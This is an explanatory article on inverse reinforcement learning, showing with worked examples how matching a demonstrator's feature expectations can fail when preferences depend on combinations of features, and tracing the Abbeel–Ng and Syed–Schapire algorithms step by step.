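# Feature-expectation matching when a demonstrator's preferences depend on combinations of features

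## What does it mean to match a demonstrator's feature expectations?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from someone's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) repeats Stuart Russell's 1998 definition, in which the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, plus a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. The approach is useful because many tasks are easier to show than to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, choice of lane, pedestrians and much else. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

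Feature-expectation matching summarises the demonstrator's behaviour as a list of averages, such as how much of the time the car is in the right lane and how often it hits something, and looks for a policy with the same averages. If the demonstrator values each listed property separately, a policy that matches the list performs as well as the demonstrator. But people often value combinations of properties. For example, a vaccine shipment is worth sending only if a cold pack travels in the same box, and a learner could send the right number of vaccines and cold packs but put them in separate boxes.

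### A drive across a city

These methods are usually set in a Markov decision process, a model of someone who acts step by step in an uncertain world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

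Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. The robot could copy each turn, but this fails at the first junction the expert never visited. It could instead learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs. These properties are called features. Let the state be the stretch of road the car is on, and the action the turn at its end. Each stretch has two yes/no features. "Fast" is 1 if the speed limit is high, and "stop" is 1 if the stretch ends at a stop sign. The demonstrator always starts on the same fast stretch, then takes route A on half the days and route B on the other half. The car arrives after three stretches, and all features and rewards are 0 from then on.

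| Step t | Weight (γ = 0.9) | Route A: fast, stop | Route B: fast, stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Route A gives "fast" a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and "stop" a total of 0.9. Route B gives 1 and 0.81. Averaged over the two kinds of day, the totals are 1.45 and 0.855, and this pair is the demonstrator's feature expectation. In general, for a policy π and a vector φ(s) of feature values in state s,

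μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

where the expectation runs over everything that chance decides: the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the way the world responds to them. The result has one entry per feature, however many states there are. For features between 0 and 1, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, note that no entry can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is simply the sum of all the discount weights (here 10). Multiplying an entry by 1−γ therefore turns it into a share between 0 and 1. For a yes/no feature this share is the feature average, the discounted fraction of time in which the feature is present.

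Now suppose that the reward is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum of the features: R(s) = w·φ(s), with one fixed weight per feature. Three lines then give the value of any policy:

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ], because the reward is linear;

= w·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], because the weights are constants and come out of the sum and the expectation;

= w·μ(π), by the definition of μ.

In the city example, suppose "fast" has a weight of 0.6 and "stop" has a weight of −0.4. Adding up the rewards step by step gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.78 for route A and 0.6 − 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.276 for route B, which average to 0.528. Multiplying the weights by the feature expectations gives the same result, since 0.6 × 1.45 − 0.4 × 0.855 = 0.528.

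### The guarantee, and how little it asks for

The learner does not know w, but two policies with the same μ have the same w·μ for any w. Gleave and Toyer (2022) state in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an imitator whose expected feature counts exactly equal the demonstrator's must obtain the same reward under the unknown true reward function.

Exact equality is rare in practice, so Abbeel and Ng prove an approximate version. Write πᴰ for the demonstrator's policy and πᴸ for the learner's, and suppose that the straight-line distance between μ(πᴸ) and μ(πᴰ) is at most ε. Suppose too that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Then

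|w·μ(πᴸ) − w·μ(πᴰ)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(πᴸ) − μ(πᴰ)‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths), and the second holds because a vector whose absolute entries sum to at most 1 has length at most 1. A learner in the city who reaches 1.40 and 0.90 instead of 1.45 and 0.855 is at a distance of about 0.067. That learner loses 0.048 under the weights above, and the loss cannot exceed 0.067 under any permitted weights. These losses are discounted totals. The per-step bound is (1−γ)ε, so with γ = 0.99, a learner at a distance of 1 loses at most 0.01 units of reward per step.

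The learner doesn't need to find the true weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly guesses weights and computes the best policy for them. They say it may fail to recover the demonstrator's reward, and that their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. This helps because behaviour rarely determines the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. The demonstrator need not be optimal either. A driver with the weights above would do best to take route A every day. The driver in the example takes it on half of the days, but a learner who matches the feature expectations of 1.45 and 0.855 still gets the same 0.528.

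Many different policies can match the same feature expectations. Songhwai Oh, in a 2026 robot-learning course at Seoul National University, notes that the matching condition has too many solutions. Later methods add a rule for choosing among them, most often the maximum-entropy principle, which prefers the most random behaviour that fits. The choice doesn't affect value when the reward is linear in the features, because all matching policies are then equally good, but it starts to matter when the reward is nonlinear.

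Abbeel and Ng also tried the method in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the style they labelled "nice", which meant avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane, the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle and 13% in the left. The learned policy spent 60%, 23% and 9% in the same lanes and almost never collided. Nobody had written down a reward for any of the styles, so Abbeel and Ng had no true scores to compare. They judged by watching instead, and reported that the learned policy reproduced the style in all five cases. This is decent evidence that matched averages can look right to an observer, but it cannot test the guarantee.

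Twenty years on, the argument is still standard teaching. Gammelli and colleagues, in the version of their textbook dated 23 October 2026, assume that the true reward is linear in known features, define the feature expectation, and derive the same ε bound. They require only that the weight vector has length at most 1, which admits slightly more rewards. They conclude that it "suffices" to match the expert's feature expectations within a small tolerance. Current research also relies on the linear-reward assumption. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with very large populations of interacting agents, states it as a numbered assumption and combines it with the matching condition to prove that the learned policy is an equilibrium.

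### The step that carries the argument

The argument above depends on the first of its three lines, which replaces R(sₜ) with w·φ(sₜ). The other two are routine algebra. The replacement is valid only if the true reward lies in the feature span, the set of all weighted sums of the given features plus a constant. The constant c adds c/(1−γ) to every policy's value, so it doesn't affect how policies compare. If the reward lies outside the span, there is no w to take out of the expectation, and equal feature expectations no longer imply equal value.

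Even an ordinary preference can fall outside the span. Suppose the driver minds a stop sign more on a fast road, where stopping means braking hard and then regaining speed, so there is an extra penalty of 0.5 when both features are present. No weighted sum of "fast" and "stop", plus a constant, can represent this penalty. The penalty is zero when neither feature is present, so the constant must be zero. It is also zero when only one is present, so each weight must be zero. The sum is then 0 for a fast road with a stop sign, when it should be −0.5.

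Abbeel and Ng explicitly assumed that the reward is linear in the features. They called this assumption "fairly unrestrictive" if the set of features is rich enough, and noted that, in the limiting case, a separate feature for each state-action pair can express any reward. They also listed rewards that are non-linear in the features as an important open problem, and claimed only that performance degrades gracefully when the reward lies slightly outside the features' span. Their defence therefore depends on having a rich enough feature list, and whoever writes the list has to know in advance which combinations the demonstrator cares about.

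The limiting case has a name of its own. With one feature per state–action pair, the feature expectation becomes the occupancy measure. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the relative frequencies with which a policy visits each state–action pair, discounted by how far in the future the visit lies. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

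ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

the probability of the action in that state times the discounted number of visits to the state. They use two facts about it. The expected total of any cost, linear or not, is the sum of ρ(s, a) times the cost of (s, a), and the same holds for rewards. And each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a theorem they take from Syed and colleagues. A learner who matched the whole occupancy measure would therefore match the demonstrator's value under every reward defined on states and actions, combinations included.

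A feature expectation reduces the occupancy measure ρ, a table with an entry for every state and action, to one number per feature: μ(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) φ(s, a). Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves most entries of the full table at exactly zero, so a learner that matched it exactly could never do anything absent from the demonstrations. Feature averages are much easier to estimate. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations that suffices for a given accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. However, as Ho and Ermon note for costs, matching these averages does not guarantee imitation unless the true cost function lies in the class that the features define.

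For yes/no features, the compression discards the joint frequency, which here is the discounted count of stretches that are on fast roads and also end at a stop sign. The entries for "fast" and "stop" are separate discounted counts of each feature. In the table, the joint frequency is 0.9 for route A and 0 for route B, hence 0.45 for the demonstrator, and it cannot be calculated from the demonstrator's two entries, 1.45 and 0.855. The extra penalty of 0.5 lowers the demonstrator's value from 0.528 to 0.528 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.303, and this whole reduction depends on the joint frequency, which the learner never compared. Osa and colleagues observe that a learner can match higher moments of the feature distribution as well as its mean. The joint frequency of two yes/no features is such a moment, the expected value of their product, but the learner compares it only if someone adds the product to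 the feature list.

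## How can two policies have the same feature averages but different combinations?

Suppose a clerk must ship one vaccine and one cold pack, and can put each in either of two parcels. This example is smaller than the drive across the city and has only four possible outcomes, so we can check each one. The vaccine spoils without cooling, so it is worth 1 if the cold pack is in the same parcel and 0 otherwise. Each parcel has two yes/no features, "vaccine" and "cold pack". The clerk packs parcel 1 and then parcel 2, so each parcel is one time step, and for now there is no discounting.

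| Placement | Parcel 1: vaccine, cold pack | Parcel 2: vaccine, cold pack | Feature counts | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in parcel 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Both in parcel 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Vaccine in 1, cold pack in 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Cold pack in 1, vaccine in 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

A linear reward gives each parcel a weight v if it holds the vaccine, a weight k if it holds the cold pack, and a constant c. The rewards for the two parcels add up to v + k + 2c in all four rows, so no choice of weights can make a useful shipment score higher than a useless one. Every policy that ships both items is a matched policy, including one that always splits them and so never delivers a usable vaccine.

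Discounting changes the counts but doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.9, an item in parcel 2 counts for 0.9, so a linear reward can differ between early and late items. Suppose the demonstrator always packs the items together and flips a coin to choose the parcel. The feature expectations are then (0.95, 0.95), the average of (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). If the learner always splits the items and flips a coin to decide which goes first, its feature expectations are the average of (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), which is also (0.95, 0.95).

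### The number that the averages leave open

Let p be the share of parcels that hold a vaccine, q the share that hold a cold pack, and j the share that hold both. These three numbers fill in the whole table of joint frequencies:

| | Cold pack | No cold pack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | j | p − j | p |
| No vaccine | q − j | 1 − p − q + j | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The four inner cells must add up to 1, so three numbers determine them. The two feature averages give p and q, but j can still take any value that leaves no cell negative. In the clerk's case, p and q are both 1/2, and j is 1/2 if the items travel together and 0 if they travel apart. The demonstrator's reward per parcel is j, with no separate reward for either feature alone, so matching the averages does not fix the reward.

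Statisticians face the same problem with elections. Forcina (2025), in *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference*, considers how to work out which voters switched parties between two elections. Official records give each party's total in each election, but the secret ballot hides how individual voters combined their choices. In one example, 40 people fall into three groups of 8, 20 and 12 on one question and three groups of 12, 7 and 21 on another, and 2,160 different tables fit those totals. Choosing the table that makes the totals most probable doesn't solve the problem. Forcina proves that the likelihood has peaks at extreme tables, which have the strongest association the totals allow once the categories are suitably reordered. Forcina concludes that it is essentially impossible to infer the association from the totals of a single table.

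Unlike the election statistician, a learner that watches demonstrations can see the joint table. But feature-expectation matching uses only the averages, so more demonstrations only make the estimates of p and q more accurate.

Survey data show how much the share of people with both features can vary when the average for each feature is fixed. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied credit-card debt and car loans among 3,360 respondents to a 2019 American survey. Given the share of respondents with each kind of debt, anywhere from 0 to 40.6% could have had both. The true figure was 28.0%. Wu and Xiao also calculated the overlap under the assumption that the two debts were unrelated among people who own investments and among people who don't. This calculation preserves both averages and how each debt varies with investment ownership, but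 it gives an overlap of 21.2%. An estimate based on it would miss about a quarter of the households with both debts, even though every single-question share would be correct.

### Where the joint information disappears

A feature expectation averages over several things at once, and each kind of averaging can hide a combination.

Suppose the clerk sends one parcel a day, and each day is a separate episode. The demonstrator packs both items on half the days and sends an empty parcel on the other half. A learner sends the vaccine alone on half the days and the cold pack alone on the rest. Both have feature averages of (1/2, 1/2), but none of the learner's parcels has the same contents as any of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's method can produce such mixtures because it can output a policy that randomly picks one of several component policies at the start of each episode and follows it to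 the end. "Vaccine only" has feature expectations of (1, 0) and "cold pack only" has (0, 1). Neither matches the demonstrator's averages, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an exact match.

In this example, the full occupancy measure would reveal the mistake, but it is not enough when the demonstrator cares about an episode as a whole. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, give an imitation task with two states in which the expert spends a third of the time in one and two thirds in the other. Each episode lasts 12 steps. A policy optimised for the average over infinitely many episodes sometimes produced single episodes with the wrong split, while one optimised for single episodes, which can take account of where it has already been, reproduced the expert's split perfectly. Mutti and colleagues point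 out that scoring only the average of the episodes loses each episode's own score. This matters most when there is only one real run, as when a robot trained in a simulator is deployed in the real world.

Adding up features over time steps hides whether they were present at the same moment. Suppose a van carries cash for one hour of the day and has a guard for one hour. Without discounting, the totals are (1, 1) whether the guard rides with the cash or in the empty van. This information is lost even within a single episode with no randomness. The same thing happens with the split vaccine shipments, where the features are present one step apart.

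Adding a "cash and guard together" feature would fix the van example, because both facts are true at the same moment. But some preferences link choices made at different moments, and no feature of a single state and action can capture them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a task with two states and two actions in which the only acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. Suppose some reward made both acceptable policies optimal. One takes action 1 in the first state and the other takes action 2, so both actions must be optimal there. The same is true in the second state. The two policies that repeat the same action must then also be optimal, even though they are unacceptable. Abel and colleagues also give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward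 that depends only on the current position and action can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

To test whether the problem arises beyond hand-built examples, Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were impossible to express as a reward. Random sets of policies aren't human preferences, so this is little evidence of how often people want something a reward can't express. The limits also depend on what the state records. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that they apply to rewards defined on the same state space, and reports that a simple procedure for building a richer state resolves one of the counterexamples. If the robot's state included its previous direction, for instance, a reward could penalise each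 change of direction.

Sometimes one of the two features describes surroundings that the agent can't change. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that can pass freely above a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. Suppose the stove is hot in half of all runs, and the features are "hot" and "above the stove".

| Policy | Share of runs with "hot" | Share with "above the stove" | Share with both |
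|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator: passes above only when the stove is cold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Learner that flips a coin and ignores the stove | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Learner that passes above only when the stove is hot | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three match. The learner would match the average for "hot" whatever it did, because it can't influence that feature. Only "above the stove" constrains its behaviour. Adding more facts about the surroundings to the feature list, such as the time of day or the number of people in the kitchen, wouldn't constrain it further unless the list also included their combinations with the robot's position.

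### Three kinds of interacting preference

Preferences can depend on combinations of features in several ways, and a linear reward fails differently for each. In the table below, x and y are two yes/no features.

| Preference | Both | Only x | Only y | Neither | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure conjunction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | xy |
| Both-or-neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − x − y + 2xy |
| Sign flips with context y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −x + 2xy |

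The average of xy is the joint frequency j, and the feature averages determine every other term. Two matched policies can therefore differ in value only through j, multiplied by the coefficient of xy. For any reward on two yes/no features, that coefficient is

R(both) − R(only x) − R(only y) + R(neither).

It is 1 for the pure conjunction and 2 for the other two preferences. It is 0 exactly when the reward is linear, in which case only the averages matter. Decision theorists call this case additive independence.

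The vaccine and cold pack example is a pure conjunction, and so is the stove example, with a penalty instead of a reward. In such cases, a single weight per feature can at least have the right sign. Adding a cold pack never makes a parcel worse, and with positive weights on both items, the parcel that holds both still scores highest.

For a both-or-neither preference in the same example, suppose the clerk's manager counts a parcel as correct if it holds both items or is empty, since a cold pack on its own is a waste. The two parcels together then score 2 when the items travel together and 0 when they are split. A cold pack now improves a parcel that holds a vaccine and spoils one that doesn't, so neither a positive nor a negative weight on cold packs is right for every parcel. If half the parcels hold vaccines and the clerk adds cold packs without checking for a vaccine, the average benefit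 is zero.

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a diner who prefers red wine with vegetable soup but white wine with fish soup, so the sign of the preference depends on context. Let x be 1 for red wine and 0 for white, and let y be 1 for vegetable soup and 0 for fish soup. Red is then better than white by 1 on vegetable evenings and worse by 1 on fish evenings. (The diner also prefers fish soup overall, which adds a term in y alone and leaves the coefficient of xy unchanged.) If the kitchen serves vegetable soup on four evenings out of five, red wine is better on average by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A fixed positive weight on red therefore seems reasonable, but it gives the wrong wine whenever fish soup is served, which is one evening in five.

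The both-or-neither formula and the sign-flip formula differ by 1 − y. If the agent can't influence y, as when the kitchen chooses the soup, this difference is the same for every policy, so the two preferences rank all policies identically. The rankings can differ when the agent also chooses y, because leaving out both features earns 1 under the both-or-neither preference, the same as including both, but 0 under the sign-flip preference.

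In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, the preferred shirt depends on a combination of two other garments. Someone dressing for the evening wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, because a white one would look too dull, and a white shirt if they differ, because a red one would look too flashy. Suppose the dresser has to wear whichever jacket and trousers are clean, and each is independently black or white with equal probability. A dresser who always picks the preferred shirt and one who always picks the other shirt both wear red on half of all evenings. Both wear red with a black jacket on a quarter of evenings, and red with black trousers on a quarter. Every combination of two garments is equally frequent for both dressers, so only the frequencies of all three garments together distinguish them.

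## What does the Abbeel–Ng algorithm learn when only combinations matter?

Many policies can match a demonstrator's feature averages, but a learner ends up with only one, so in practice it matters which. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is simple enough to run by hand on the one-parcel-a-day example, where the demonstrator sends both items on half the days and nothing on the rest, giving feature averages of (½, ½). Suppose the demonstrator has a both-or-neither preference and so receives the maximum reward of 1 every day.

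### The projection version, step by step

Abbeel and Ng give two versions of their algorithm. The simpler one, the projection method, keeps track of a point μ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. Write μE for the demonstrator's feature expectations (E for "expert"). The steps are:

1. Pick any policy at random, compute its feature expectations, and let μ̄ be that point.
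2. Set the weights to w = μE − μ̄, so that a feature gets a positive weight if the demonstrator has more of it than the current mixture.
3. Stop if the length of w, which is the distance from μ̄ to μE, is at most a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, find the policy that earns the most under the reward w·φ, and compute its feature expectations μ.
5. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μE on the line through μ̄ and μ, and go back to step 2.

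The move in step 5 covers a fraction α = (μ − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖² of the way from μ̄ to μ. To turn these moves into a policy, Zahavy and colleagues add a step that multiplies the probability of every earlier policy by 1 − α and gives the new policy probability α. Abbeel and Ng instead compute the probabilities at the end, by finding the mixture of all the policies that comes closest to μE. They prove that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features, the discount factor and ε, but not on the number of states.

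Suppose the random starting policy is "vaccine only", so μ̄ = (1, 0). The weights are (½, ½) − (1, 0) = (−½, ½). Under these weights, "vaccine only" scores −½, "both" and "nothing" score 0, and "cold pack only" scores ½. The best policy is therefore "cold pack only", whose feature expectations are (0, 1). The fraction α is (−1, 1)·(−½, ½) / 2 = ½, which moves μ̄ halfway to (0, 1), to (½, ½). The distance to μE is now zero, so the algorithm stops. The final mixture sends only the vaccine on half the days and only the cold pack on the other half. It matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly, but the learner earns a reward of 0 while the demonstrator earns 1.

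The same steps from other starting policies give different results:

| Starting policy | First weights | Policy found | Final mixture earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | (−½, ½) | Cold pack only | 0 |
| Cold pack only | (½, −½) | Vaccine only | 0 |
| Both | (−½, −½) | Nothing | 1 |
| Nothing | (½, ½) | Both | 1 |
| All four equally often | (0, 0) | None, stops at once | ½ |

The four possible parcels form the corners of a square with μE at its centre. "Vaccine only" and "cold pack only" are at opposite ends of one diagonal, and "both" and "nothing" are at opposite ends of the other. The first weights point from the starting corner through the centre, so the best policy under them is the opposite corner. The starting corner therefore decides which diagonal the algorithm ends up on. The demonstrations can't influence this, because they affect the algorithm only through μE, which is the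 same in every row.

The algorithm can also fail when the split isn't even. If the demonstrator sends both items on 60% of days and nothing on 40%, μE is (0.6, 0.6). Starting from "vaccine only", the algorithm again finds "cold pack only" and moves to (½, ½), which is now 0.14 from μE. The next weights are (0.1, 0.1), so the best policy is "both", and moving one fifth of the way toward it reaches (0.6, 0.6). The final mixture sends only the vaccine on 40% of days, only the cold pack on 40%, and both on 20%. It earns 0.2, while the demonstrator still earns 1.

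No policy in the mixture behaves like the demonstrator, but replacing the mixture with a single policy does not raise the reward. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to convert any mixture into one stationary policy, which uses fixed action probabilities in each state. The method averages the occupancy measures of the component policies, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. The new policy then chooses each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state. This policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, so it earns the same reward, even if the reward is nonlinear in the features. For the clerk, the policy tosses a coin each morning between a lone vaccine and a lone cold pack, and it also earns 0.

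Faster optimisation doesn't help either. Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection method is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way of minimising a function over a convex set, with the squared distance to μE as the function. They use this to build a variant with "away steps", which quickly remove probability from policies that don't help to reduce the distance. The variant converged faster than the original in their tests. But both diagonals reduce the distance to zero, so minimising it doesn't favour the right one.

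### The maximum-margin version and the returned set

Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, Abbeel and Ng's other version picks the one under which the demonstrator outscores every earlier policy by the largest margin. It stops when that margin is at most ε. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) builds on this version, keeping the same rule for the weights but accepting nearly optimal policies in each round.

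Abbeel and Ng point out that choosing these weights is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the whole algorithm this way. In each round, the learner trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator from every policy found so far, then looks for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the demonstrator's.

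Starting from "vaccine only", this version also finds "cold pack only". The demonstrator's point now lies midway between the two policies, so no straight line can put it on one side and both policies on the other. The margin is zero, and the algorithm stops with the same useless mixture. A classifier given data on individual parcels could easily separate the demonstrator from these policies, because the demonstrator never sends a vaccine alone, but this classifier is given only the averages.

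Having a person choose among the learned policies could be a safeguard. Abbeel and Ng prove that when the algorithm stops, for every weight vector of length at most 1, at least one of the policies it found scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. They suggest that a designer could test the policies and pick an acceptable one, and show that with k features the designer never needs to test more than k + 1. They chose their highway policies by inspection. A human inspector knows that vaccines spoil, so inspection could restore the information that the averages lost.

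In the clerk's case, though, the inspector could choose only between "vaccine only" and "cold pack only", and each earns 0. The proof works for linear rewards because the demonstrator's score is then the average of the two policies' scores, which can't exceed the higher of the two. With the true reward, the demonstrator scores 1 even though both policies score 0. The inspector would at least notice that neither policy is any good, and could run the algorithm again from a different start.

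Inspection works with the 60% demonstrator, because the set also contains "both", which earns 1. But it can fail even without any exact symmetry. Suppose the kitchen robot should avoid passing above a hot stove, and the stove is hot in 40% of runs. The demonstrator passes above it only when it is cold, so the averages for "hot" and "above the stove" are (0.4, 0.6). If the starting policy passes above the stove only when it is hot, its averages are (0.4, 0.4). The weights are then (0, 0.2), and the best policy under these weights is to pass above the stove every time, which gives (0.4, 1). Choosing this policy with probability 1/3 and the starting policy with probability 2/3 matches the demonstrator's averages exactly. Both policies pass above the stove whenever it is hot, so an inspector has no safe policy to pick.

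### Which assumption fails

The parcel example satisfies every assumption that Abbeel and Ng make except that the reward is linear in the features. The features lie between 0 and 1, the true reward never exceeds 1, and the learner can find the best policy for any weights. The features describe the clerk's action rather than a state, but Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm handles this without difficulty. The learner is also given μE exactly, so there is no sampling error.

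Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that the Abbeel–Ng algorithm also assumes the designer knows the right scale for each feature. A small distance between feature expectations can hide a large loss if the true reward depends heavily on a feature that the designer has measured on too small a scale. This is a weakness of approximate matching. The clerk's learner matches μE exactly, and an exact match stays exact however the designer rescales the features, so scaling isn't the problem here.

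Neu and Szepesvári also tested the algorithm with the wrong features. They built rewards from five random features in a 10 × 10 grid world, then gave the learner noisy versions of those features. The mean error of the maximum-margin version, which they reported because they found the projection method less reliable, rose from 0.047 to 0.247. This error measures disagreement with the demonstrator's choices rather than lost reward, and the results varied a lot. Random noise isn't an interaction between features, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about combinations, but it suggests that the algorithm depends heavily on having the right feature span.

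The learner could check the demonstrations for a problem by working out which weights make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. If vaccines have weight a and cold packs have weight b, sending both scores a + b and sending nothing scores 0. The demonstrator does each half the time, so the two choices must both be optimal, which requires a + b = 0. Sending both must also score at least as well as sending either item alone, so a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. Both weights must therefore be zero.

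Zahavy and colleagues give the geometric version of this argument. If a policy is optimal for some nonzero reward in the assumed linear class, its feature expectations lie on the boundary of the region that policies can reach. Here that region is the square, and the demonstrator's feature expectations are at its centre. A linear learner could therefore explain the demonstrator only as indifferent between all parcels or as making mistakes, although the demonstrator earns the maximum reward every day.

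Abbeel and Ng's algorithm doesn't flag this, because they allow demonstrators to be suboptimal. Zero weights don't help to choose a policy either. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises Abbeel and Ng for not proposing a way to choose between policies with the same feature counts. In the parcel example, that choice makes the difference between 0 and 1.

### A learner that tries to beat the demonstrator

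Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object instead that a learner who matches a poor demonstrator does almost as badly. To let the learner do better in such cases, they assume more about the reward. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the designer must know which direction is good for each feature. The features can range from −1 to 1, so "no collision" can be a feature with a positive weight.

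They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v* = max over policies ψ, min over weights w, of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μE ].

Mixtures count as policies here. The value v* is never negative, because the learner can always match the demonstrator. If some policy has more of every feature than the demonstrator, v* is positive, and the learner should beat the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

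Their algorithm starts with equal feature weights and finds the best policy for them. It then compares that policy with the demonstrator on each feature, shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does relatively badly, and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns an even mixture of all the policies it found. In a driving simulator, it learned from a driver who deliberately hit other cars and went off the road, but produced a policy that did neither.

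Now suppose a parcel may hold medicine A, medicine B, both or neither. Either medicine alone helps the patient and earns a reward of 1. Together they do as much harm as good, so a parcel with both earns 0, the same as an empty one. The demonstrator knows this, sends A alone on half the days and B alone on the rest, and earns 1 every day. The feature averages are (½, ½) again. A designer would reasonably mark both medicines as good, because each is good on its own.

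The algorithm starts with weights of (½, ½). Under these weights, sending both medicines scores 1, sending either one alone scores ½, and sending an empty parcel scores 0, so the best policy is to send both. Its feature expectations are (1, 1), which is ½ more than the demonstrator's on each feature. Because the difference is the same on both features, the weights stay at (½, ½) and the learner sends both medicines in every round. Its linear score is ½ higher than the demonstrator's under any permitted weights, so v* = ½, but its true reward is 0 and the demonstrator's is 1.

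"Both" is the best policy for any pair of positive weights, so a different starting point would not change the result. More demonstrations wouldn't help either. Syed and Schapire say that when v* is positive, the learned policy to some extent ignores the demonstrator and relies on the designer's prior knowledge instead. Here that prior knowledge is wrong. As Syed and colleagues explain, non-negative weights imply that an option at least as good as another on every feature must have at least as high a reward. "Both" is at least as good as "A alone" on each feature, but it is worth less.

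Syed and Schapire's theorem holds in this example but guarantees nothing useful. Under the theorem, the learner's value is at least the demonstrator's value plus v* minus an error ε, and one of the terms in ε covers rewards that the features can't represent. That term is 2εR/(1−γ), where εR is the largest gap between the true reward and a linear reward whose weights minimize that gap. The weights add up to 1, so "both" always has a linear score of 1 when its true worth is 0, and εR is 1. With one-step episodes γ is 0, so ε must be more than 2. The guaranteed minimum is therefore below 1 + ½ − 2 = −½, and every policy earns at least that much. The designer can't calculate εR without knowing the true reward, and so can't tell from v* = ½ that the guarantee is useless.

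Later methods make the same kind of assumption. Syed and colleagues replace the repeated rounds with a single linear program that maximises the learner's smallest lead over the demonstrator on any feature. For the two medicines, it picks "both" immediately. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) compare the learner with individual demonstrations instead of their average, which keeps more information. But they also reason that if the learner does at least as well as a demonstration on every cost feature, its behaviour must be acceptable to the demonstrator. This relies on an assumption they describe as mild: each feature's cost can be nonlinear as long as it always rises with the feature, but the total must still be a weighted sum with non-negative weights. If the costs are "A is missing" and "B is missing", sending both medicines is at least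 as good as every demonstration on both costs.

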